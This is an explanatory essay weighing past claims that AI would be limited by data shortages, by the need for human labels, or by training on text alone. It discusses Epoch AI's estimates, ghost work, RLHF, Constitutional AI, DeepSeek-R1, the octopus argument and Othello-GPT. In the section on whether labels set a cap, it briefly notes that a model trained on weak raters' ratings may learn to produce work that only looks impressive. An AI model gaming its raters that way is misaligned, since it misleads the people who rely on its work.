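The amount of text used to train language models was growing several-fold every year, much faster than the amount people write. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) estimated both trends in *Will we run out of data?* and concluded that developers would use up the stock of high-quality text, probably before 2026. Lower-quality text would last until some time between 2030 and 2050. They said that progress might slow unless developers found new sources of data or learned to use data much better.

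In 2024, Epoch AI revised its estimate of how much text is available to train language models. Developers had found that carefully filtered web pages could work as well as books and edited articles, and that models could benefit from training on the same text several times. The new estimate was about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which models would exhaust between 2026 and 2032. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference in December 2024 that pretraining as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet.

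The best evidence on whether a data shortage has held models back is the *pretraining loss*, the average of −log *p* on text that the model has not seen. A lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) reports how well its base models predict the company's own code. Using those results, METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculates that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the amount of data and computing, would suggest a slowdown.

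These figures cover one company and one kind of text, and they don't show whether the improvement came from more data, better data or better algorithms. They therefore don't refute the estimate of how much text exists, but they are strong evidence against the idea that a shortage would stall pretraining around now. The forecast implied a permanent limit only if developers couldn't get more out of the same text, and they evidently can.

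### Children and robots

The mild version of this argument, that networks need far more examples than people, remains true of language. The BabyLM Challenge, a contest begun in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words of training text, roughly what a child has heard by early adolescence. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on over 15 trillion word fragments, around 100,000 times as much. The comparison is a little unfair, because children also see, hear and touch things. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old's eyes have taken in about 50 times as much raw data as the largest language models had read. But much of that visual data is repetitive, and blind children also learn to talk. Nobody has yet built a network that learns language as well as a child does from what a child hears.

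The shortage of data is a practical problem for robots. The internet is full of text, but people never wrote down the forces and finger movements that go into folding a shirt. In *Good old-fashioned engineering can close the 100,000-year "data gap" in robotics* (2025), the roboticist Ken Goldberg estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, and robots have nothing close to that much experience to learn from. Developers try to fill the gap with simulation, video of people at work and operators who steer robots by hand. Goldberg suggested using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then collecting data while they work.

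## Arguments that AI will always need people to label its data

The operators who steer robots by hand to produce training data belong to a large and mostly hidden workforce. Since the mid-2000s, companies have hired people over the internet to make, tag and check the examples that AI systems learn from, usually for very little money. A few researchers met these workers, and some concluded that the work would never go away. As a ceiling argument, this treats labels as the required property, which AI needs for any task and only people can supply.

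### Ghost work

Anthropologist Mary Gray and computer scientist Siddharth Suri, both then at Microsoft Research, named this work in their book *Ghost Work* (2019), which draws on five years of research in the United States and India, including more than 200 interviews. One worker, Joan, lived in Houston and earned about $40 for a ten-hour day judging whether pictures that social media users had flagged were obscene. Justin, a stay-at-home father, labelled photographs of furniture and had to look up "camelback couch", a couch with a curved back, before he could start. Gray and Suri explained that a search engine needs at least a few hundred pictures with that label before it can recognize a new picture of a camelback couch.

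In 2017, Gray and Suri described "the paradox of automation's last mile" in *The Humans Working Behind the AI Curtain*, an article for the *Harvard Business Review*. As AI improves, it keeps creating and destroying temporary markets for new kinds of human work. Software takes over a task, people think of a harder use for the software, and workers step in where it fails. Gray and Suri wrote in the article that the mix of people and AI would not disappear soon, and in their 2019 book that nobody can be sure whether the last mile will ever be completed.

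They were also not very impressed by AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best player of the board game Go in 2017, because Go has fixed rules and a clear definition of winning. Nobody can define the best wedding venue, and people would disagree about it anyway.

Gray went further in a May 2019 interview with The Verge, *How Silicon Valley’s successes are fueled by an underclass of ‘ghost workers’*. Asked why she didn't expect better technology to end this work, she said that language and style keep changing, so AI will keep needing people to label data. She described hearing "silent anger" in a speaker's voice as a human capacity, and concluded that there are cases where AI will "always fall short". She also said that following someone who mixes Spanish and English is intractably hard for AI because too little data exists.

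The strongest claims came from France. Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020), in *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*, combined 908 survey responses from a French platform with interviews of workers and companies, and sorted the work into three kinds:

- *Preparation* means producing and tagging data. One unemployed 25-year-old drew circles around tomatoes in pictures of salads and had no idea what for.
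- *Verification* means checking what a finished system does. A transcriber spent six months comparing a virtual assistant's transcripts with the recordings.
- *Impersonation* means doing by hand what customers believe a machine does. The founders of Julie Desk, an email assistant that schedules meetings, answered every request themselves for eight months before they had the software.

Tubaro and colleagues concluded that this labour is a structural part of AI production and will not vanish when the technology matures. They wrote that verification "will always have to be performed". But they limited their conclusions to AI based on statistical learning, and to a world in which investors stay enthusiastic. One of their premises was that reinforcement learning works only in special domains such as games, which was a fair description in 2020.

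Readers of this work can come away believing any of these:

- Companies will go on paying people to make and check data for AI.
- Every new ability needs new human labels.
- Human labels cap what AI can do.

The researchers cared most about pay and working conditions, and they argued at length only for the claim about pay, which puts no limit on what AI can do. The claim about new abilities does imply a limit wherever nobody can produce the labels, and the claim about a cap is an explicit claim that AI's abilities have a limit.

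### How training moved away from labels

In 2019, developers who wanted a system to recognize something new usually started by collecting labels. Today they start with self-supervised pretraining, which gives a model many abilities that nobody labelled data for, as GPT-3 showed by learning tasks from a few examples. Pretraining also works for speech. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) trained a network on 53,000 hours of speech without transcripts by hiding stretches of the sound and having the network identify what was missing. With ten minutes of transcribed speech, the network then reached a word error rate of 4.8% on clean audiobook recordings.

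OpenAI's CLIP refuted the couch example about twenty months after *Ghost Work* appeared. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes training the system on 400 million images from the internet and the text that accompanied them. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with written descriptions and picks the closest match, so a user can add a category by typing its name. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, CLIP did as well as a well-known network trained on 1.28 million hand-labelled pictures, without using any of those pictures.

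A model that has only been pretrained tends to continue a question instead of answering it, so developers brought people back to shape its behaviour. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers and rank the model's answers. Human raters preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained on this data to those of GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. The smaller model can't have known more than GPT-3, so it mainly learned from the ratings to use what it knew in the way people wanted.

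Anthropic then handed part of the rating to a model. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) described the method in *Constitutional AI*:

1. The model answers a request that invites a harmful reply.
2. A prompt asks the model to criticize its answer in light of a written principle and then rewrite it.
3. The developers train the model on the rewritten answers.
4. The retrained model produces pairs of answers, and an AI model picks the one that fits a principle better.
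5. Reinforcement learning then uses those picks in place of human ratings.

People wrote the principles, including sixteen for the reinforcement learning stage, but nobody labelled answers as harmful or harmless. Anthropic still used human ratings for helpfulness. The following year *RLAIF*, by Lee, Phatale and colleagues, compared AI ratings with human ratings on summaries. People preferred the summaries of a model trained on AI ratings to those of an ordinary model 71% of the time, against 73% for a model trained on human ratings. The two trained models tied when compared directly.

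The biggest break with labels came when rewards could be computed without human judgment. For example, a model might make 16 attempts to find how many positive integers below 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The answer is 400, and 4 attempts reach it. Several others end in 301 because they subtract the multiples of 2 and of 5 from 999 but forget that this removes the multiples of 10 twice. A short program compares each final number with 400 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt a score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The training procedure adjusts the weights to make the steps of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these scores, then moves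 on to another question. Nobody reads the reasoning, so an attempt that reaches 400 by luck also gets a reward of 1.

In *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) used this kind of reward to train a pretrained model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, without sample solutions or human ratings. The model received only questions with checkable answers and a small extra reward for using the required format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% with this training, and to 86.7% when the researchers took the most common answer from many attempts. It also began to write longer solutions and recheck its own steps, without any examples of this from the researchers.

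R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, so for the model it released to the public, DeepSeek added a few thousand curated examples and, later, ratings for helpfulness. The company needed this data to make the model pleasant to use, but not to make it able to solve the problems.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also removed the need for people to write the questions and the answer key. Its model writes a short program and an input for it, and a computer runs the program to find the output. The model then has to predict the output from the program and the input, find an input that gives a certain output, or reconstruct the program from examples of both. Its reward for setting a problem is 1 minus the share of attempts that solve it, or zero if none do, so hard but solvable problems score highest. Training started with a single program that returns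 its input unchanged. A model with 7 billion weights gained an average of 15.2 percentage points on mathematics tests, although it had trained only on small programs.

The claim that every new ability needs new human labels has failed. All these models did begin by learning from text and pictures that people made, but this supports the claim only if every caption and web page counts as a label. The claim would then mean just that AI learns from what people have produced, which nobody disputed.

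### Whether labels set a cap

The argument for a cap is that a network trained to reproduce people's answers can at best match those people. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, had already shown a way around this. DeepMind trained it only on games against itself, starting from random moves, and not on games against AlphaGo, as Gray and Suri wrote. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Gray and Suri could fairly reply that go is not like real work, but the same approach later worked in programming and mathematics, where results can be checked, including on research problems that no labeller could have solved.

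Flawed labels don't strictly cap a model's performance, even when it learns directly from them. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as weak as GPT-2, many of them wrong. They reported that on language tasks GPT-4 then performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, far better than its teacher but worse than it would have with correct answers. GPT-4 had learned much about the tasks in pretraining, so poor labels were enough to indicate what the researchers wanted.

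However, the method worked badly at predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The argument for a cap has some merit here. A rater who can't tell a good contract from an excellent one can't reliably rate the excellent one higher, and a model trained on that person's ratings may learn to write contracts that only look impressive.

### Silent anger

Emotion is a good test of this, because no program can check what a caller feels. When Gray gave her interview, call centres could already buy software that flagged angry callers, so she can't have meant that machines detect no anger at all. Diemerling, Stresemann and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on 1.5-second audio clips of actors expressing emotions, and found that the networks named the emotion about as accurately as human listeners do.

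Recognizing emotion in spontaneous speech is harder. In a 2024 contest on podcast recordings, systems had to choose among eight categories, and the winning entry had a macro-F1 score of 35.7%. Macro-F1 is the average of the scores for each emotion, which count both misses and false alarms. Guessing would get roughly 12%. In a similar contest in 2025, one of the strongest entries reached about 44%. The answer key is the majority vote of a panel of listeners who often disagree, so an individual listener wouldn't score anywhere near 100% either.

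None of this quite tests silent anger, if that means anger the caller is hiding. Only the caller knows about that anger, and the panels could report only what they heard. Gray's example, as worded, is therefore untested for both people and machines. A company might detect hidden anger without hiring labellers by training a system to predict which callers will cancel their accounts the next day.

Her other example has fared worse. Chatbots now write and understand Spanglish well, and nobody had to label it for them. They learned it in pretraining, and developers can teach them new slang the same way by adding recent text.

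### What companies pay experts for

Developers are spending more than ever on labeled data, even though they can do without labels for much of their work. Tubaro and colleagues quoted an industry estimate of over $500 million for the whole world market in data preparation in 2018. In the first half of 2026, one company, Mercor, had revenue of $614 million, 70% more than a year before, according to Zhidongxi (2026), a Chinese technology outlet relaying a report by The Information. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that develop AI models, and Mercor paid about two-thirds of it to contractors. In November, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that investors had put in another $750 million and valued the company at $20 billion. He also wrote that demand for specialized knowledge "compounds" as models improve,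 though his company has an interest in that claim because it sells such knowledge.

Mercor's competitors are of similar size. Surge AI passed $1 billion in annual revenue in 2024, and in 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI. Handshake's chief executive said on a podcast in August 2026 that the company, which started out helping students find jobs, had taken little more than a year to build a training-data business with about $1 billion in revenue. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business site, reported that experts receive 60–70% of that revenue.

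The buyers want something different from what Joan and Justin supplied. Recruiters now offer civil rights lawyers $400 an hour to train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Such experts mostly write *rubrics*, detailed lists of what a good piece of work must contain. *Their New Job Is Teaching AI to Replace Them* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site ifeng, follows a former journalist, Katya, who joined several hundred people on a Mercor project. They made up questions that a chatbot user might ask, wrote the ideal answer to each, and listed the criteria that made it ideal. Each task took hours.

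Companies pay experts to write rubrics because a program can test whether code works, but not whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is any good. An expert can write a rubric in an afternoon, and a grading model can then apply it to thousands of attempts and turn the results into rewards.

Surge AI, which sells such data, published *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of AI agents on tax work that illustrates the judgement involved. In one example, a client called Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether to close the sale in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly answers that both dates qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit, which requires the seller to have lived in the home for two of the previous five years. But it doesn't warn her that she will lose the tax break if the sale slips past August 2027. An accountant would know to mention this and would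 include it in a rubric.

This is close to the distinction Gray and Suri drew in 2019 between playing go and choosing a wedding venue, which requires human discernment. The distinction was sound, but they overestimated how many tasks require it, and the number has been shrinking. Tax returns, which they listed among those tasks, can now be partly checked against a rubric.

The claim that companies will keep paying people to label data still holds. AI developers have strong reasons to cut this bill and better tools for doing so than anyone else, yet it keeps growing. This shows that the labour is worth its price at present, but not that it is indispensable. Working conditions also still resemble what the researchers found. Mercor cancelled a project days after one worker, Katya, started on it, and she had been counting on the money for an apartment deposit.

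### Casilli in 2025

Antonio Casilli, one of Tubaro's co-authors, restated the argument in 2025, after most of these changes in training. "Data work will remain necessary as long as we continue to develop AI", he told Arets in *The myth of automation*. He reasoned that developers must keep training their systems, adapt them to what new customers want, and check them for errors. Nothing since then has contradicted him, and Foody gives nearly the same reasons for expecting Mercor to grow. Casilli's claim is also more modest than it sounds, because a system that people must regularly maintain may still outperform them.

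He put the workforce at about 150 million people, citing World Bank and Oxford estimates, but those estimates include online gig workers of every kind, including freelance designers and translators. His pay figure is more reliable. Data workers in Kenya earn around $400 a month, he said, which is what the recruiters now offer American lawyers for an hour.

Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *No Last Mile*, tried to turn the upkeep argument into economics. Ali Ansari founded micro1, a company that sells human-made training data, so he too has an interest in the result. In the model, AI capability is a stock that wears out as tasks, rules and standards change, and workers rebuild it. In the long run the share of all labour that goes into this work is

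s = γδ / (γδ + (1 − α)(r + δ)),

where δ is the fraction of capability lost each period, γ measures how strongly capability raises output, r is the discount rate, and 1 − α measures how strongly ordinary labour raises output. If δ is above zero, so is s, however good AI gets. Ansari and colleagues estimate that s would settle at 5–7% of all labour.

The result depends on the assumption that only people can rebuild the stock. Suppose machines also do some of the upkeep, the amount that a fraction m of the whole workforce could do. If x stands for γδ / ((1 − α)(r + δ)), the original share is x / (1 + x), and with the machines' help it becomes (x − m) / (1 + x). It reaches zero when m equals x, which is between 5% and 8% on the paper's estimate. The model therefore can't show that people will always be needed for this work, because the answer depends on how much of it machines learn to do. Handshake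 is already developing automatic graders to reduce its reliance on experts.

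## Arguments that text alone cannot give understanding

Today's language models learned most of what they know from unlabelled text. One group of critics argued that no amount of text can teach a system what words mean. In their view, a word gets its meaning from a link to something outside language, such as an object, an experience or the speaker's goal. Researchers call this link *grounding*. The critics argued that a system trained only on text encounters the words but not what they are linked to.

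The argument that a system trained only on text lacks understanding implies a limit on performance only if that lack will show in what the system does. Most critics who made the argument claimed it would, and some gave examples specific enough to check.

### The octopus

The computational linguists Bender and Koller made the most careful version of this argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They defined meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent, roughly what a speaker can use the expression to convey. They defined understanding as getting from *e* to *i*. Because training text contains only *e*, they concluded that a language model, which they defined as any system trained only to predict strings, cannot learn meaning even in principle.

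"Climbing towards NLU" (2020) uses a story to illustrate the argument that text alone cannot give understanding. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

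The octopus handles small talk well because a reply only has to fit with what came before. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus has never met a coconut or a rope, so it repeats something B used to say, like "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. Bender and Koller wrote that A would discover the deception at this point if the bear had not eaten A first.

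The system in Searle's Chinese room answers perfectly without understanding anything. Bender and Koller went further and predicted that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". In December 2019 they tested this on GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year. When they typed in a plea for help from someone chased by a bear, GPT-2 returned "You're not going to get away with this!" They then rewrote the prompt as a story in which a survivalist gives advice. In one of five completions, the survivalist recommended punching the bear with a stick, running to the store and later giving the bear all the sticks. They also had GPT-2 finish "Three plus five equals", and it produced seven, six, ten and five, and once no number at all. Bender and Koller wrote that the sum was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM" (language model).

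They proposed two stricter tests as well:

- Train a model on all the Java code on GitHub, without any inputs or outputs, then ask it to run a program.
- Train a model on English text and on a pile of photographs, with nothing connecting the two, then ask how many dogs in a picture are jumping.

They admitted that both tests are unfair, and said the unfairness was the point, since the training data lacks what the task needs.

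In "Climbing towards NLU" (2020), Bender and Koller limited their claim to systems trained only to predict text. They argued that more text wouldn't help, because people always have new things to say, and the octopus in their thought experiment, which learns only from intercepted messages, would have to memorize infinitely many replies. The weakest step in this argument is the assumption that a system without grounding can only memorize. They conceded that code on GitHub includes unit tests, which pair inputs with outputs, and that a learner equipped to recognize those would have partial grounding. They also exempted systems trained on images, on records of whether a conversation succeeded, or on question-answering data.

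They also cited evidence from how children learn language. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't pick up German from it. American babies who heard a live Mandarin speaker learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds, but those who heard a recording didn't. These are good reasons to think that people need interaction to learn a language. But as Papert had earlier objected to Dreyfus, how people learn something doesn't settle how a machine must learn it.

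### Mitchell, LeCun and Browning

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had made a looser version of the argument in the *New York Times* in November 2018. *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning* (Mitchell, 2019), a reprint of that essay, takes the phrase "barrier of meaning" from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who wondered whether AI would ever crash it. Her evidence was a list of odd mistakes. Her phone heard "the bareheaded man" as "the bear headed man". Google Translate rendered a pig's pen as *stylo*, the French for a writing pen. Pasting a small elephant into a picture of a living room made image recognition programs misidentify the furniture.

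This essay doesn't claim that AI has a permanent limit, though people often list it among the failed claims that do. Mitchell wrote that bigger networks and more data alone were *unlikely* to get past the barrier, and that the field would need to study human thinking again. She was certain only that forecasts of human-level AI within a decade or so would fall short. Translation programs now usually translate "pen" as an enclosure in a sentence about putting a pig in a pen.

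Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of modern deep learning, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022 (episode *Yann LeCun*) that nobody can make a machine intelligent purely from text, because text holds a tiny amount of information compared with what we need to know. For example, anyone can see that pushing a table also moves the object on it, but he believed that no text in the world explains this. He said that a machine trained on text, even a "GPT 5000", is "never going to learn about this."

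In August 2022, Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning argued in the *Noema* essay *AI and the limits of language* that language is a compressed and narrow way of recording knowledge. In their view, it describes objects and their relations well, but irregular shapes, movement and skill badly. They argued that language works for people because people already share a wordless understanding of the world, which a machine trained only on language lacks. Browning and LeCun concluded that such a machine "will never approximate human intelligence", even if its training continues until "the heat death of the universe."

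In "AI and the Limits of Language" (2022), Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun allowed that predicting words gives a model "some genuine understanding", and that it has to learn real skills, such as solving word problems, to predict well. But they thought this understanding was shallow, and compared the model to a student who has picked up a professor's jargon. Their evidence included two claims that anyone could check: that the models have a memory of "roughly a paragraph", and that a model can explain how to do long division without being able to do it.

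### Checking the examples

Bender and Koller's claim that arithmetic was beyond "any pure LM" was the first to fail. It failed before it was published, and within six months of their GPT-2 trial. They presented the octopus argument at a conference in the first week of July 2020, but Brown and colleagues had already posted their GPT-3 results at the end of May. GPT-3, a pure language model in exactly Bender and Koller's sense, got every two-digit sum right when the prompt included examples, and about three-quarters of them right without any.

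It is harder to say when a model could first answer the octopus thought experiment's question about the bear, because practical advice has no answer key. ChatGPT gave sensible advice when asked about bears: don't run, look large, back away, and keep the sticks between you and the animal. OpenAI released it in November 2022, two years and four months after the thought experiment was published. OpenAI had also trained it on human ratings, so it wasn't a pure language model, but its knowledge of bears came from text, not from the ratings.

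Guerzhoy (2024) observes in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* that the story is an argument about language models only if the octopus is a fair stand-in for one. The model knew something because it had read hunting manuals, accident reports and physics textbooks, while the octopus had only overheard two people chatting.

ChatGPT also gave the right answer about the object on the table, ten months after LeCun's interview. The answer can't simply have come from the interview, because ChatGPT's training text mostly ended in September 2021. LeCun was also wrong about what people have written down. Mechanics textbooks contain many examples of blocks resting on moving surfaces, and they explain both when the block moves with the surface and when it slides. Friction keeps the block moving with the surface as long as the surface accelerates at no more than μ*g*, where μ is the coefficient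 of friction and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. If μ is 0.4, the limit is about 3.9 metres per second squared. Above that limit the block slides, which is how the tablecloth trick works.

A model can answer one question about physics correctly and still be unreliable on others. In 2024 Freethink, an online magazine, published a puzzle in which a man puts a tomato, a potato and a carrot on a plate, turns the plate upside down several times, and counts the vegetables still on top. The answer is zero, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leading models at the time, usually answered one or two.

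Browning and LeCun's claim about memory was already out of date when they wrote it. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at once, or about 1,500 words. They may have meant that a chatbot loses track of a conversation well before reaching that limit, which was often true. In March 2023 OpenAI offered a version of GPT-4 that could take in about fifty pages, and within months Anthropic's Claude could take in a short novel.

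Long division is the most interesting of these cases. Take 7,386 ÷ 6:

1. 6 goes into 7 once, remainder 1.
2. Bring down the 3 to make 13. 6 goes in twice, remainder 1.
3. Bring down the 8 to make 18. 6 goes in three times, remainder 0.
4. Bring down the 6. 6 goes in once, so the answer is 1,231.

A model that has to print the answer immediately must do all of this in a single pass through its layers, and it fails with longer numbers. A model that writes out the steps needs only the last remainder and the next digit at each step. Browning and LeCun granted that models can explain the method, and that ability is most of what a model needs to carry it out, provided it follows its own explanation. GPT-4 did this for short problems in 2023. The reasoning models that OpenAI and others have released since late 2024 do it reliably, and many chatbots run a line of code instead.

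| Test | Set by | First met by | Time to first demonstration | How developers trained the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sums in words | Bender and Koller, July 2020 | GPT-3, May 2020 | None | Text prediction only |
| Advice on the bear | Bender and Koller, July 2020 | ChatGPT, November 2022, at the latest | 2 years 4 months | Text, then human ratings |
| Object on a pushed table | LeCun, January 2022 | ChatGPT, November 2022, at the latest | 10 months | Text, then human ratings |
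| Memory beyond a paragraph | Browning and LeCun, August 2022 | GPT-3, May 2020 | None | Text prediction only |
| Doing long division | Browning and LeCun, August 2022 | GPT-4, March 2023, at the latest | 7 months | Text and images, then human ratings |

### Whether passing shows understanding

Bender and Koller need not conclude from this that GPT-3 understood "three". *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that their definition rules out understanding in any system that deals only with form, whatever answers it gives. Julian Michael, a researcher in language processing, defended the octopus story along similar lines soon after it came out. In *To Dissect an Octopus* he called the scenarios "illustrative, not diagnostic", meaning that they were intended to convey the idea, not to serve as a test.

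That is a fair reading of the story, but it fits poorly with the appendix, where Bender and Koller ran the prompts and drew a conclusion about every pure language model. They also discussed translation systems that other researchers had trained without any translated examples, on separate collections of text in each language. Bender and Koller said that if such systems ever matched ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but that it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Anyone can respond the same way to a model that handles the bear prompt well. Each such response keeps the definition of understanding but shortens the list of tasks said to require it.

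Their argument makes two claims that should be judged separately. They predicted that the lack of grounding would show in simple sums, and that prediction has failed. Their other claim, that a text-trained system has no meaning, is untested, and no behaviour could test it.

*Understanding* also has several meanings, and *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) argues that critics go wrong by treating them as one. Text is obviously enough for knowing how concepts relate to each other, but being able to do things in the world also requires motor skills. The paper also jokes that the octopus, which joins a conversation because it is lonely, already knows what conversation is for.

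Stevan Harnad, the cognitive scientist who named the symbol grounding problem in 1990, offers a test for grounding. *Can Toy Robotic Capacities Make Top-Down Meet Bottom-Up?* responds to a video in which a robot from the company Figure chats, using OpenAI's software, while it handles objects. Harnad called the robot "still ungrounded" and wrote that it would be grounded if it could do what it does in the video with *anything* it can talk about. No robot can do that yet, but one could someday be observed doing it.

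### Othello

Another approach is to check whether a text-trained network contains an internal representation of the situation its text describes. This is very hard for ordinary language, because nobody can write down the whole situation, but anyone can do so for a board game.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT, which they named Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves in Othello. In this game, players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. Each training game was a string of squares, such as C5 or D6, from a vocabulary of 60 "words", and the network was trained only to predict the next word. It was never shown a board or told the rules, or even told that C4 is next to C5. The experiment is about as close as anyone has come to Bender and Koller's Java test under controlled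 conditions.

After Othello-GPT was trained on transcripts of Othello games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorization, Li and colleagues trained another copy on games that never opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time on games it could not have seen.

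They then used *probes* to look for the board inside the network. A probe is a separate classifier that takes the network's internal numbers at some point in a game and predicts whether a given square is black, white or empty. A linear probe, the simplest kind, was wrong on at least 20% of squares. A slightly more complex probe was wrong on only 1.7% when it used the seventh of the network's eight layers. The same kind of probe was wrong on 26% when it used an untrained network, so the 1.7% result didn't come from the probe alone.

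A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also interfered with the network. They adjusted its internal numbers partway through a calculation until the probe's output showed one disc with its colour changed, then let the network finish. If the network was using that internal board, its predictions should now fit the altered position, and they did. Counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, the network made an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for a network that ignored the change. On 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, and that the network therefore couldn't have learned from examples, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59.

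The linear probes failed because the researchers had trained them to classify discs as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reported that the same network records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. That label switches every turn even when the disc's colour stays the same, so a linear probe for colour gets a signal that keeps reversing. A linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" works well. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the experiment with seven kinds of language model, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. All seven learned the board layout, and their internal features resembled each other's.

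The Othello experiment refutes a common summary of the text-only argument, that a predictor of words can only store which words tend to go together. It shows that a pure predictor can build a working model of what produced its text. It is weaker evidence against Bender and Koller's own argument. A record of Othello moves completely determines the state of the board, whereas a conversation leaves out most of the world it is about. The experimenters, not the network, also made the connection between a pattern of numbers and a disc on a real board. Similarly, the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment could have a perfect internal map of the island without knowing which island it represented.

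The evidence suggests that last link may be fairly easy to add, though the question is still open. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reviews experiments in which the internal representations of separately trained text and image models line up after a simple linear transformation. The text model places words for similar things near each other, the image model does the same with pictures, and the overall shapes match. This comes close to the photograph test, but if researchers use captioned pictures to find the transformation, the captions supply the connection that Bender and Koller left out. Refuting them on their own terms would require finding the transformation from the two shapes alone.

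### "But that isn't language alone"

A defender of the heat-death sentence could reply that it covers only systems trained on language alone. The best models of 2026 also train on images, use tools, and learn by trial and error, so on this view nothing they do can count against it.

The reply is correct about the models of 2026, but it doesn't cover the earlier evidence. GPT-3 and Othello-GPT only predicted text. Neither ChatGPT in 2022 nor the early version of GPT-4 that Bubeck and colleagues studied had seen any images. Asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, ChatGPT finished by putting the eggs on the nail, while GPT-4 laid the eggs on the book in a three-by-three grid to spread the weight and put the laptop flat on top. The models' physical sense had improved a great deal without images. GPT-4o, which OpenAI trained on images and sound, still got the upside-down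 plate wrong.

Trial and error gives the argument a better defense. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned competition mathematics from text followed by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. A program that marks answers right or wrong supplies something that wasn't in the text, and Bender and Koller had already said that unit tests would count as partial grounding, so by their standard the argument doesn't cover R1-Zero. But the reward only indicates whether a number matches. That gives the model very little contact with the world, far less than the years of watching and handling things that Browning and LeCun thought essential.

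The heat-death claim is untested as worded. Nobody has pushed text-only training to its limit, and developers have no reason to, since images and rewards are available and help. Browning and LeCun also didn't say how close counts as "approximate". Both checkable claims they offered as support have failed, so their argument has partly failed, and LeCun's claim about the table has failed completely.

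### What the critics say now

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, changed his mind about where AI was going. In January 2018 he wrote in *The Atlantic* that Google Translate was shallow. He had given it a passage about a couple who own two of everything, his car and her car, his towels and her towels, and the French version lost track of whose was whose. He thought machines might eventually do better, but that they would need real understanding and were very far from it. By the middle of 2023 he told an interviewer that the progress of language models had overturned some of his deepest beliefs, that this was traumatic, and that AI might soon leave humanity behind. At about the same time, however, he complained in another *Atlantic* article that an essay GPT-4 had written in his voice was hollow and sounded nothing like him.

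Mitchell, Hofstadter's former doctoral student, has changed her view less. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review in June 2026, she quoted the heat-death line with evident sympathy, but conceded that language at the scale of modern training captures an enormous amount about the physical and social worlds. She now bases her argument on the pattern of mistakes that models make. Researchers at Apple took a school problem about a boy who picks 44 kiwis, then 58, then double the first number, and added that five of them were a bit small. The answer is still 190, but every model they tested did worse on problems with such irrelevant details. She concludes from such errors that whatever models of the world these systems have, they "are not like ours". She is probably right, but this is a much weaker claim than that a barrier exists. The Apple tests used models from around 2024, and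 a system can make mistakes people wouldn't while doing more and more of what people do.

Bender has kept her position, and in 2025 she co-wrote *The AI Con*, a book against the industry's claims. LeCun has also kept his view about text. In mid-2023, according to Citi Newsroom, he told a conference in Paris that systems like ChatGPT were not even as smart as dogs, because developers had trained them only on text.

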